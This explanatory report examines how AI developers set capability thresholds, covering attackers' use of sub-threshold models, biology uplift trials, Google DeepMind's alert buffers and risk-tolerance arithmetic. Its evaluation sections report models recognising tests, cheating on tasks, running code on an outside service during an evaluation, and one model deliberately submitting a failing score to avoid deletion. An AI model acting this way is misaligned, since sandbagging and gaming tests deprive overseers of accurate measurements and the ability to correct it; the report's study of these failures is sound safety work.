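Attackers already use models that their developers have placed below a cyber threshold. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had mostly used AI to work faster, but over the previous year had begun to deploy malware that itself used AI. Google (2025) named North Korea, Iran and China among the countries whose state-sponsored groups had tried to misuse AI, for purposes ranging from researching targets to stealing data.

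The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), covered the last quarter of 2025 and found that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reported that many government-backed groups were using AI at every stage of their attacks.

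Google DeepMind placed both Gemini 3 Pro and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro below its cyber CCL, so any Gemini model these groups used in late 2025 was very probably below it too.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold for its models. Its 2025 policy said that the right threshold was not yet clear, and Anterola and colleagues note that the company dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

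By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Google also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw not yet known to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. The case shows how serious AI-assisted attacks have become, but it isn't evidence about models below the threshold in particular.

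These reports show that capable attackers find sub-threshold models useful, but not how much harm the models added. A government hacking group that writes its phishing emails with Gemini might have sent the same emails without it, but more slowly. The companies also know only about the misuse they detect. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't.

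### Controlled studies of uplift

Researchers have made this comparison mostly in biology, and have found much larger effects at a computer than in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several AI models. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI did better than experts without it.

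As a precaution, Anthropic had treated one of the models, Claude Opus 4, as above its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results.

The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. Uplift could increase as people get better at using them.

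A study by the UK AI Security Institute, which CSIS cites, had a similar result. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if one in ten people could do this without a model, about one in three could do it with one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had the internet, and the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with safety filters turned off. For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance on tasks that resemble the production of a virus from its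 genetic sequence.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three main tasks. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI would make a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty was large, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6 times as likely.

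This is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in the laboratory in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the main tasks. The participants were also novices, and according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with some university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

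*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of uplift below a threshold. The researchers, most of them from Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary CBRN attacks. Some used a search engine, some used an unreleased AI model, and some used the model only to revise a plan they had already written. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

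The team decided in advance that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Radiological plans met this standard, but chemical, biological and nuclear plans did not. For chemical plans, the model's improvement to the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold, but the model did not improve the science.

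Under a rule like Google DeepMind's, the chemical result would be acceptable because it was below the threshold. Amazon's team added safeguards before release where results had met or come close to the threshold, especially in the radiological domain. The team then repeated the tests and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study can't show how many would have worked.

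Smaller studies are harder to interpret. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection compared its Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, by asking novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. But the study had few participants, one extreme result and no laboratory work, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hong and colleagues estimated.

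### Harms that need a complete chain

Some harms require an attacker to succeed at every step in a long series. A model that helps with only some of those steps may add almost nothing to the risk.

Suppose a biological attack has five stages. A novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the two planning stages, but only a 1% chance of completing each of the three practical ones. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 4 million. If a model guarantees success at both planning stages, the chance rises to 1 in a million. The model has quadrupled the risk, but even if 3,000 novices tried with its help, the expected number of successes would be only 0.003. Wide access, which made the sub-threshold model so harmful in the earlier example, adds little risk here.

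There is good evidence that some harms work like this. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, and find that obtaining the materials, turning them into a weapon and delivering it depend mainly on physical resources and practical skill. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 94% of participants failed to complete the main tasks, even though they had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. The cyber results also fit this pattern, since models completed more and more steps of the simulated attack for over a year before any finished it.

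The argument works better for some harms and attackers than for others:

| Harm | What the attacker still needs | Could partial help add almost nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Enriched material and specialised facilities | Very plausible, except for states that already have much of this |
| Biological attack with mass casualties | Materials, laboratory skill and a means of delivery | Plausible for novices, but less so for trained biologists with a laboratory |
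| Takeover of a well-defended network | The steps that the model can't complete | Plausible for unskilled attackers, but not for hackers who can do those steps |
| Large-scale political manipulation | An audience and access to platforms | Plausible for newcomers, but not for groups with a large following |
| Phishing, fraud and common malware | Very little | Implausible, because saving time allows more attempts |

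The table shows why the argument can't justify a general rule about sub-threshold models. The argument depends on the attacker lacking something that the model doesn't provide. But a government laboratory may have everything it needs for a biological weapon except one piece of expert advice, which a sub-threshold model might provide.

It also assumes there is only one way to complete each stage. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker may have several ways to obtain or release a biological agent. The chance of completing the stage is then at least as high as that of the best method, and a calculation that considers only one will underestimate the risk.

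Even where the argument is right, it offers little reassurance about a model just below the level. If a harm requires every step in a chain, the risk may stay close to zero while a model learns most of the steps, and then jump when it learns the last one. A new tool or a more skilled user could also supply that step after release. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, and for these harms the margin has to be large enough to cover what tools and users might add.

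## How sure can a developer be that a model is below the level?

A margin of safety only helps if the developer knows roughly how close its model is to the critical capability level (CCL). Because Google DeepMind can't find this out by letting attackers try the model, it tests abilities that an attacker would need, and experts judge from the results whether the model could have reached the CCL.

Google DeepMind studied real cyber attacks and identified four areas of skill: researching a target, building hacking tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. It worked with an outside partner to develop 50 challenges that test these skills, 12 of them at the level of an experienced professional. If a model fails most of the hard ones, the company infers that it wouldn't make serious attacks much cheaper, and so wouldn't add enough expected harm to reach the CCL.

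A developer can usually learn more from a low score than from a high one. Google DeepMind regards the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as necessary for causing harm but not sufficient. A model that answers badly therefore probably can't help an attacker much, though good answers don't show that a model would be useful in a laboratory. However, a low score is only reassuring if it reflects what the model can really do.

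### Why a score can be too low

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through tools, prompting, extra computation or further training. If they do it badly, they underestimate the model. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, later did significantly better on hacking tests than it had in the company's original published results. The company thought the likely causes were further training and better software for running the model as an agent. To the extent that the software was responsible, the original results had underestimated the model.

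Google DeepMind has since put more effort into elicitation. For the cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro, it added a web search tool and a tool for reading long files, and allowed more steps per attempt. It still acknowledges in its current framework that others may work much harder to bring out a model's abilities than it does when assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

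Good elicitation doesn't help if the test covers the wrong task. In May 2025, Google DeepMind noted that its older hacking challenges could not rule out the cyber uplift CCL, because a model might speed up human attackers at stages the challenges didn't cover. In biology, much of the difficulty is in hands-on skills that people rarely write down, and Google DeepMind describes its tests as "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

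A model can also fail a test because the test is broken. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyber evaluation that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. While trying to cheat, the model being tested ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A model that gave up would have received the same failing score, and the testers might have taken that score as evidence that it lacked the ability.

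Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Google DeepMind counts a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of many attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, testers who make 10 attempts have only about a 10% chance of seeing a success. With 75 attempts, the number Google DeepMind used for Gemini 3 Pro, the chance is 53%, and with 200 it is 87%. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed.

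The number of challenges is also small. If a model could complete one in ten realistic attacks, it would still fail all of 13 randomly chosen ones about a quarter of the time. Test designers don't choose challenges at random, so the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

Finally, testers may not have the exact model that users will get. Google DeepMind ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then compared the final version's general abilities, did limited extra testing, and found insufficient reason to repeat the full set. This is a practical way to handle a model that changes until shortly before release, but the developer must also infer that the earlier results still apply to the final version.

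### Models that recognise a test

All of these errors can occur even when a model performs as well as it can. A model that detects that it is being tested may also behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

Models have become much better at recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the US think tank IAPS, cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who search a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion will therefore miss most cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

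A model that recognizes it is being tested can behave differently as a result. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that this had already influenced tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual fear is that models behave better in tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not change its performance significantly, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed it substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted performance in opposite directions.

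A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested the model on a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The figures come from one task, and peralice called the work very tentative.

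These experiments measured how models behave, whereas a CCL depends on what a model can do. A model that refrains from cheating hasn't become worse at hacking. Recognising a test makes a model's capability score too low only if the model then deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

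Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro in every domain and read some transcripts by hand. Staff found several cases where the model clearly identified its environment as artificial, but none where it underperformed on purpose. The model also solved only one of four tests of stealth and three of eleven tests of understanding its own situation, which makes sophisticated deception less likely. But these low scores are weaker evidence against sandbagging, because a model capable of it could underperform on those tests too.

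Developers can reduce the problem by making tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, proposes building tests from real conversations with a recent model, with identifying details removed. This should work well for common kinds of misbehaviour, but it is less useful for measuring whether a model could help with a biological weapon, since very few ordinary conversations would bring out that ability.

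### What a negative result is worth

Suppose that before testing Larch, the imaginary new model, Google DeepMind thinks there is a 20% chance it has crossed the cyber CCL. The tests flag 80% of models that have crossed and 10% of those that haven't. If the tests don't flag Larch, how likely is it to have crossed anyway?

Of 1,000 hypothetical models in Larch's position, 200 have crossed the CCL, and the tests catch 160 of them and miss 40. The other 800 have not crossed, and 720 of them correctly test negative. Of the 760 negative results, 40 are wrong, so the chance that Larch has crossed is about 5%.

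If the tests catch only half the models that have crossed the level, they miss 100, so a model that tests negative has about a 12% chance (100 of 820) of having crossed it. Weak elicitation could easily lower the detection rate this much.

The answer also depends on how likely a crossing was in the first place:

| Chance of a crossing before the test | Chance after a negative result, if the test catches 80% | Chance after a negative result, if the test catches 50% |
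|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% | 36% |

The same negative result therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve. In 2024, a developer could assume before testing that any model was unlikely to be near a CCL, and needed little evidence from its tests. When a new model is more capable than one that already came close to a CCL, the developer needs much more evidence from its tests.

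A second negative result helps if the two tests fail for different reasons. A negative result from a second, independent test with the same error rates lowers the 5% to about 1%. But if both tests missed that Larch had crossed the level because the testers gave it poor tools, the second result adds almost no evidence. Outside evaluators are most useful when they use their own methods, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro.

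No developer can measure these error rates from experience. To find out how often a test catches a model that has crossed the CCL, a developer would need a set of models already known to have crossed it. The reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro give neither a catch rate nor a starting probability. Google DeepMind relies instead on a safety margin of unspecified size and on its precautionary rule for doubtful cases.

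### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Even a perfect test measures a model's capabilities only on the day of the test. The safety buffer between the alert threshold and the CCL is meant to cover the models Google DeepMind builds before its next round of tests.

The faster models improve, the further below the CCL a company must set its alert threshold. Suppose models' measured ability doubles every eight months and the company tests them every four months. Ability then grows by a factor of 2<sup>4/8</sup>, or about 1.41, between rounds. A model just below the alert threshold today could have a successor 1.41 times as capable at the next round. To keep that successor below the CCL, the company must set the threshold at about 71% of the CCL (1 ÷ 1.41).

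If ability doubles every three months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>4/3</sup>, or about 2.52, in the same period. The alert must then be at about 40% of the level. The table shows how the result changes with the time between rounds:

| Measured ability doubles every | Tests every 2 months | Tests every 4 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 84% | 71% | 59% |
| 3 months | 63% | 40% | 25% |

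The company may also need time to prepare safeguards after an alert. If it tests every four months and needs two more months to put protections in place, the six-month column applies. The alert should be lower still to allow for measurement error. If the tests might show only 80% of a model's true ability, an alert at 71% of the level should move to about 57%.

If the company underestimates how fast ability grows, a model could pass the CCL before the next round of tests. Suppose the company expects ability to double every eight months and sets its alert at 71% of the CCL, but ability actually doubles every three months. A model just under the alert could then have a successor at the CCL within six weeks, and by the next round of tests the newest model could be at almost 1.8 times the CCL.

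This arithmetic assumes a score on which doubling is meaningful, such as the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. If the CCL corresponded to a 40-hour task, the alert would be at about 28 hours in the slower case and 16 hours in the faster one. The arithmetic doesn't work for the number of challenges solved, because a model that solves 12 of 12 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that solves six, and a model that solves 11 has no room to double. Google DeepMind uses counts like these in its cyber assessments and keeps its alert thresholds internal, so outsiders can't calculate how much warning the thresholds give.

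The company also assumes that general abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Google DeepMind calls this an "approximate continuity assumption". Broad benchmarks provide good evidence for it, although scores on particular tasks sometimes jump. Even if abilities grow smoothly with these inputs, they could grow much faster each month if AI starts to do much of the research. A buffer designed to last four months might then last only one.

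Recent progress has been fast enough for this to matter. The AI Security Institute, which has studied more than 30 frontier systems, describes the pace of development as "extraordinary". In five months, Anthropic's models went from completing about a third of the attack on the simulated company network described earlier to finishing it in most attempts. If a developer tested every six months, that whole change could have happened between two tests.

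### The buffer in practice

Google DeepMind's assessments during 2025 show how these judgements work with real models:

| Model | Hard cyber challenges solved | Cyber uplift | CBRN uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 4 of 12 | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | 4 of 12 | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert reached, CCL undecided |
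| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12, and 0 of 13 in a newer set | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Alert not reached under revised criteria |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first of these models to set off the cyber alert. At the time, the CCL required a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. Google DeepMind concluded that the model fell short because it failed most of the hard challenges, which the company considered representative of real attacks. But the company thought a new version might reach the CCL within a few months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. When it updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests and found roughly the same ability.

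The company did not repeat the tests in the other domains. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored below the alert thresholds in those domains, so the company inferred that the May version was unlikely to have reached the CCLs. The buffer between the alert thresholds and the CCLs is meant to allow this kind of inference, and here it avoided a good deal of testing.

The next model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, strained the buffer more. It explores several lines of reasoning at once, and Google DeepMind tested it in full because it was much more capable than earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that eight internal and seven external experts tried to get the model's help with each stage of certain CBRN attacks, then estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the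 baseline chance of success varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages.

On this evidence, the company decided that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert, and it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. It released the model with additional safeguards and an internal safety case while it investigated further. After later analysis, it concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL.

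So the buffer was large enough, but the company's forecast was nearly wrong. In May, the company had written that models developed before the next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach the CBRN CCL. Less than three months later, it released a model and couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The company might have missed the change if it had tested only on the regular schedule, but it found it because it also tests after exceptional jumps in capability.

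By November, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges. It solved two of them through unintended shortcuts, but experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved them properly, and Google DeepMind counted both as a precaution. In the same comparison, the company credited Gemini 2.5 models with solving six challenges, although its earlier model cards had reported four. This unexplained difference shows how much a count on a small test can change between reports.

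The conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below the cyber CCL was based mainly on the newer set of challenges. The old challenges tested single difficult steps, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The new ones simulated whole attacks, in which a model might have to research a network, break in, map what it found and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges.

This is good evidence that the model couldn't carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence that it couldn't help a human attacker enough to reach the CCL, which is about uplift. In May, Google DeepMind had made the same point about its older challenges. The results were also preliminary, and the company did not report how far the model got in each attack.

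In CBRN, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert that Deep Think had reached three months before, although it was not generally weaker. It did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions, and there was no significant change on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Under the revised framework, which puts more emphasis on expected harm, the company's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time, and that its answers lacked the detail and novelty that an attacker with few resources would need. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

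These are sensible reasons for thinking the model was below the CCL. But an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from the new criteria, because Google DeepMind published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one.

### Moving the alert threshold

Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold when progress speeds up. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, provided it judges that the model's risks are acceptable and that its abilities remain "distant" from the CCL.

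Raising an alert threshold is more controversial than lowering one to account for faster progress, but there are good reasons to permit it. The threshold is a guess about which test results come before dangerous ability, and it may be wrong. Once a model has solved 11 of 12 challenges, nearly every later model will set off the same alert, whether or not it is close to the CCL. If a company could never raise the threshold, its experts would spend time on repeated false alarms, and staff might start to treat alerts as routine. The company might also choose a less sensitive alert to begin with.

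The danger is that the company sets the alert, sees a model reach it and then decides for itself that the alert was too low. By then the model is finished, competitors may be about to release theirs, and delay is expensive. The framework doesn't define "distant" or require the company to publish the change. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

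Raising the alert threshold slightly can remove much of the warning it gives. With a doubling time of eight months, an alert at 71% of the CCL gives four months' notice. If the company raises it to 85%, the notice falls to less than two months, and a model could pass both the alert and the CCL between two rounds of tests. The company can justify the higher threshold if it now tests every month, or if it has evidence that ability is growing more slowly. A result below the CCL for the latest model is not enough, because the alert is meant to give warning about the next one.

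## How can a capability threshold be derived from an acceptable level of risk?

Google DeepMind measures its safety buffer from the critical capability level (CCL), so the buffer only protects people if the CCL is set correctly. If the CCL is too high, the company could detect every model that reaches it and still release models below it that are too dangerous.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to set a capability threshold. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model, a calculation that traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to the harm and estimates how likely each step is. It uses the model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerated level, and sets the capability threshold there, or somewhat lower to leave a margin for error.

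This method could make a threshold looser as well as stricter. In 2024, companies seemed to ask mainly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. A threshold chosen this way may be too strict if few attackers can get the model, or if society has good defences.

The main advantage of starting from risk is that the limit applies directly to what people care about. A developer that caps expected deaths can use the same cap for cyber attacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds chosen by judgement may allow very different amounts of risk. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to accept whatever risk a finished model turns out to pose. A risk limit also leaves the developer free to find better safeguards, while a rule that names particular safeguards may go out of date.

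The main disadvantage of starting from an acceptable level of risk is that someone has to estimate the risk, and there have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do and governments know more about who might attack, so neither has all the information needed. A company that has to keep its risk below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. People disagree about how to value human lives, future generations and benefits such as new medicines. Because a general-purpose model has so many effects, someone must also decide which of them count against its developer.

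Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them. If a risk estimate suggests that a threshold is too high, the company could lower it, or keep it because the capability has large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. A breach of the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking a release. As risk estimates improve, companies could rely more on the limits.

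### A worked derivation

Suppose Google DeepMind wants to derive a CCL for biological weapons. The numbers here are invented. The company will tolerate an added probability of 1 in 10,000 per year that its model leads to a mass-casualty attack, and it expects 20 serious attempts a year. The model may therefore add at most 5 in a million to the chance that each attempt succeeds (1/10,000 ÷ 20). The company thinks its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, so it cuts this limit to 5 in 10 million.

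To turn that figure into a capability threshold, the company has to connect it to something it can test, because no test measures an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker must complete the laboratory work and also do everything else, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the agent. Suppose also that the chance of managing everything else is 1 in 10,000, with or without the model. An extra 5 in ten million then corresponds to an extra half a percentage point on the chance of completing the laboratory work (0.005 × 1/10,000). The CCL would be the ability to raise a novice's chance of laboratory success from, say, 1% to 1.5%.

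The answer is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Allowed increase per attempt | Allowed increase in laboratory success |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 in 10 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| Tolerance of 1 in 100,000 per year | 5 in 100 million | 0.05 points |
| 2 attempts a year | 5 in a million | 5 points |
| 30 attempts a year | 3.3 in 10 million | 0.33 points |
| 200 attempts a year | 5 in 100 million | 0.05 points |
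| Estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 | 5 in 100 million | 0.05 points |
| Chance of everything else is 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10 million | 0.05 points |

The figure of 30 attempts comes from *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which estimates how dangerous a model's instructions for biological weapons would be if someone followed them. It uses the number of mass murders in 2017 as the yearly number of attempts. The number of mass murders with guns may be a poor guide to how many people would try to make a virus, but there have been too few biological attacks to base an estimate on them.

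The example also treats the number of attempts as fixed. Suppose the model raises laboratory success from 1% to 3.5%. With 20 attempts a year, it adds 50 in a million to the yearly risk, which is half of what the company will tolerate before any safety margin. But if more criminals try because they hear that the model helps, and attempts double to 40, the added risk rises to 120 in a million and exceeds the limit. The company would therefore have to forecast how many more attempts the model will prompt, as well as how much it will help each one.

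Even if every input were right, the company would struggle to test for this CCL. A trial would need roughly 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 76. Detecting a rise of five percentage points would take about 200 people in each group, which is expensive but possible. With a strict tolerance or a wide margin, a developer would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as written tests, and estimate how scores relate to success in a laboratory.

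### Whose budget is it?

Suppose ten developers each set their limit at a 1 in 10,000 increase in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and each releases a model that adds just under that amount. If these risks add up, the total increase is almost 1 in 1,000, which is almost ten times what each developer considered tolerable.

Whether the risks add up depends partly on what each developer compares its model with. If all ten models give the same help to the same 20 attackers, and each developer compares its model with a world without AI, the developers have counted the same risk ten times, and the true total is still about 1 in 10,000. But if each developer compares its model with those already available, each release adds another 1 in 10,000, and the total reaches 1 in 1,000 with the tenth. One company could reach the same total with ten successive models.

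*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different baselines, so nobody could simply add their estimates together. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes competitors' expected models, each company might behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

One solution is to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it. If ten developers share a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 equally, each gets 1 in 100,000, and the biological CCL in the example drops from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. An equal division would be odd, though, if one company had a billion users and another had a thousand. Dividing the limit in proportion to users would fix that but would reward companies for growing. Under either rule, a new entrant would shrink everyone else's share, and companies would have to tighten thresholds for models they had already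 released. No developer can make this division alone, since it doesn't know its competitors' estimates and can't hold them to a share.

A limit also has to cover a defined set of harms. The US once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast). In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If an AI developer applied a mass-casualty limit of 1 in 10,000 separately to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, it would be accepting a total risk of up to 4 in 10,000.

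### What other industries tolerate

The question of how safe is safe enough is older than AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop risk analysis after working on the Manhattan Project. Starr distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk to society, and regulators often set separate limits for the two. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from several industries:

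| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear industry | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
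| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for an accident of the same size differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI developer can't just look up the right limit. If the mass-casualty attack in the worked example would kill 1,000 people, the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is as high as the level Britain considers unacceptable for dangerous cargo. The Dutch limit would reduce the allowed increase in laboratory success from half a percentage point to five millionths of a percentage point, and almost any useful biology model might exceed that.

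Under the Dutch rule, the maximum permitted probability of an accident falls faster than the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 per year, while one that kills ten times as many must be a hundred times less likely. An AI developer that sets a single limit for "mass-casualty" attacks does not distinguish an attack that kills a thousand people from one that kills a million.

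Many industries also use two risk limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the activity can't go ahead. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to add any more. Google DeepMind's rule that a model below every CCL is acceptable resembles the rule for this lowest band. If the company also adopted the middle band, a model just below a CCL would still need every safeguard that was worth its cost.

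Regulators have chosen these limits in three main ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Most seem to have copied other industries or countries. A few weighed costs against benefits. In shipping, for example, regulators calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces per death and applied that ratio to ships. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI if much of its value comes from scientific advances that earn its developer little.

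Risk is also harder to calculate for AI than for these industries. In 1975, the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a nuclear accident by combining the probabilities that particular parts would fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this approach assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose model used by millions of people can contribute to harm in ways that nobody has listed, and attackers deliberately look for ways that the analysts missed.

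Someone with the authority to do so also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI should come from public deliberation, and that engineers and companies cannot settle it themselves. It found that no major jurisdiction had yet made such a decision.

Raman and colleagues at Berkeley suggest that developers define a "minimal" and a "substantial" increase in risk over a base case, and compare the likelihood of each outcome with its severity. They don't choose the limits themselves, but want companies, governments and others to set them together and to accept "good, not perfect" ones. They warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range and give no clear limit. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to consider dangerous biological abilities together would improve the risk model, but someone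 would still have to choose the limit.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a related Berkeley report (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), found a few numbers in developers' existing cyber thresholds. Magic, a company that develops coding models, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws. Meta refers to flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a threshold at which a model more than doubles an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks, but later dropped it. These figures make a threshold easier to test, but they describe ability and don't give the probability of an attack.

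### Models of biological risk

The most complete attempt to connect a test result to a probability is by Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The calculation has six inputs:

1. the number of people with a given level of training
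2. the share who could make the virus in a laboratory
3. the share who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as police attention
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti first estimated these for a world without the AI abilities in question, using past attacks, comparable events, interviews and a survey of forecasters. The report then supposes that a trial finds AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus, and that AI can produce satisfactory attack plans. It assumes that some of these graduates would be more willing to try, and that trained biologists would benefit too.

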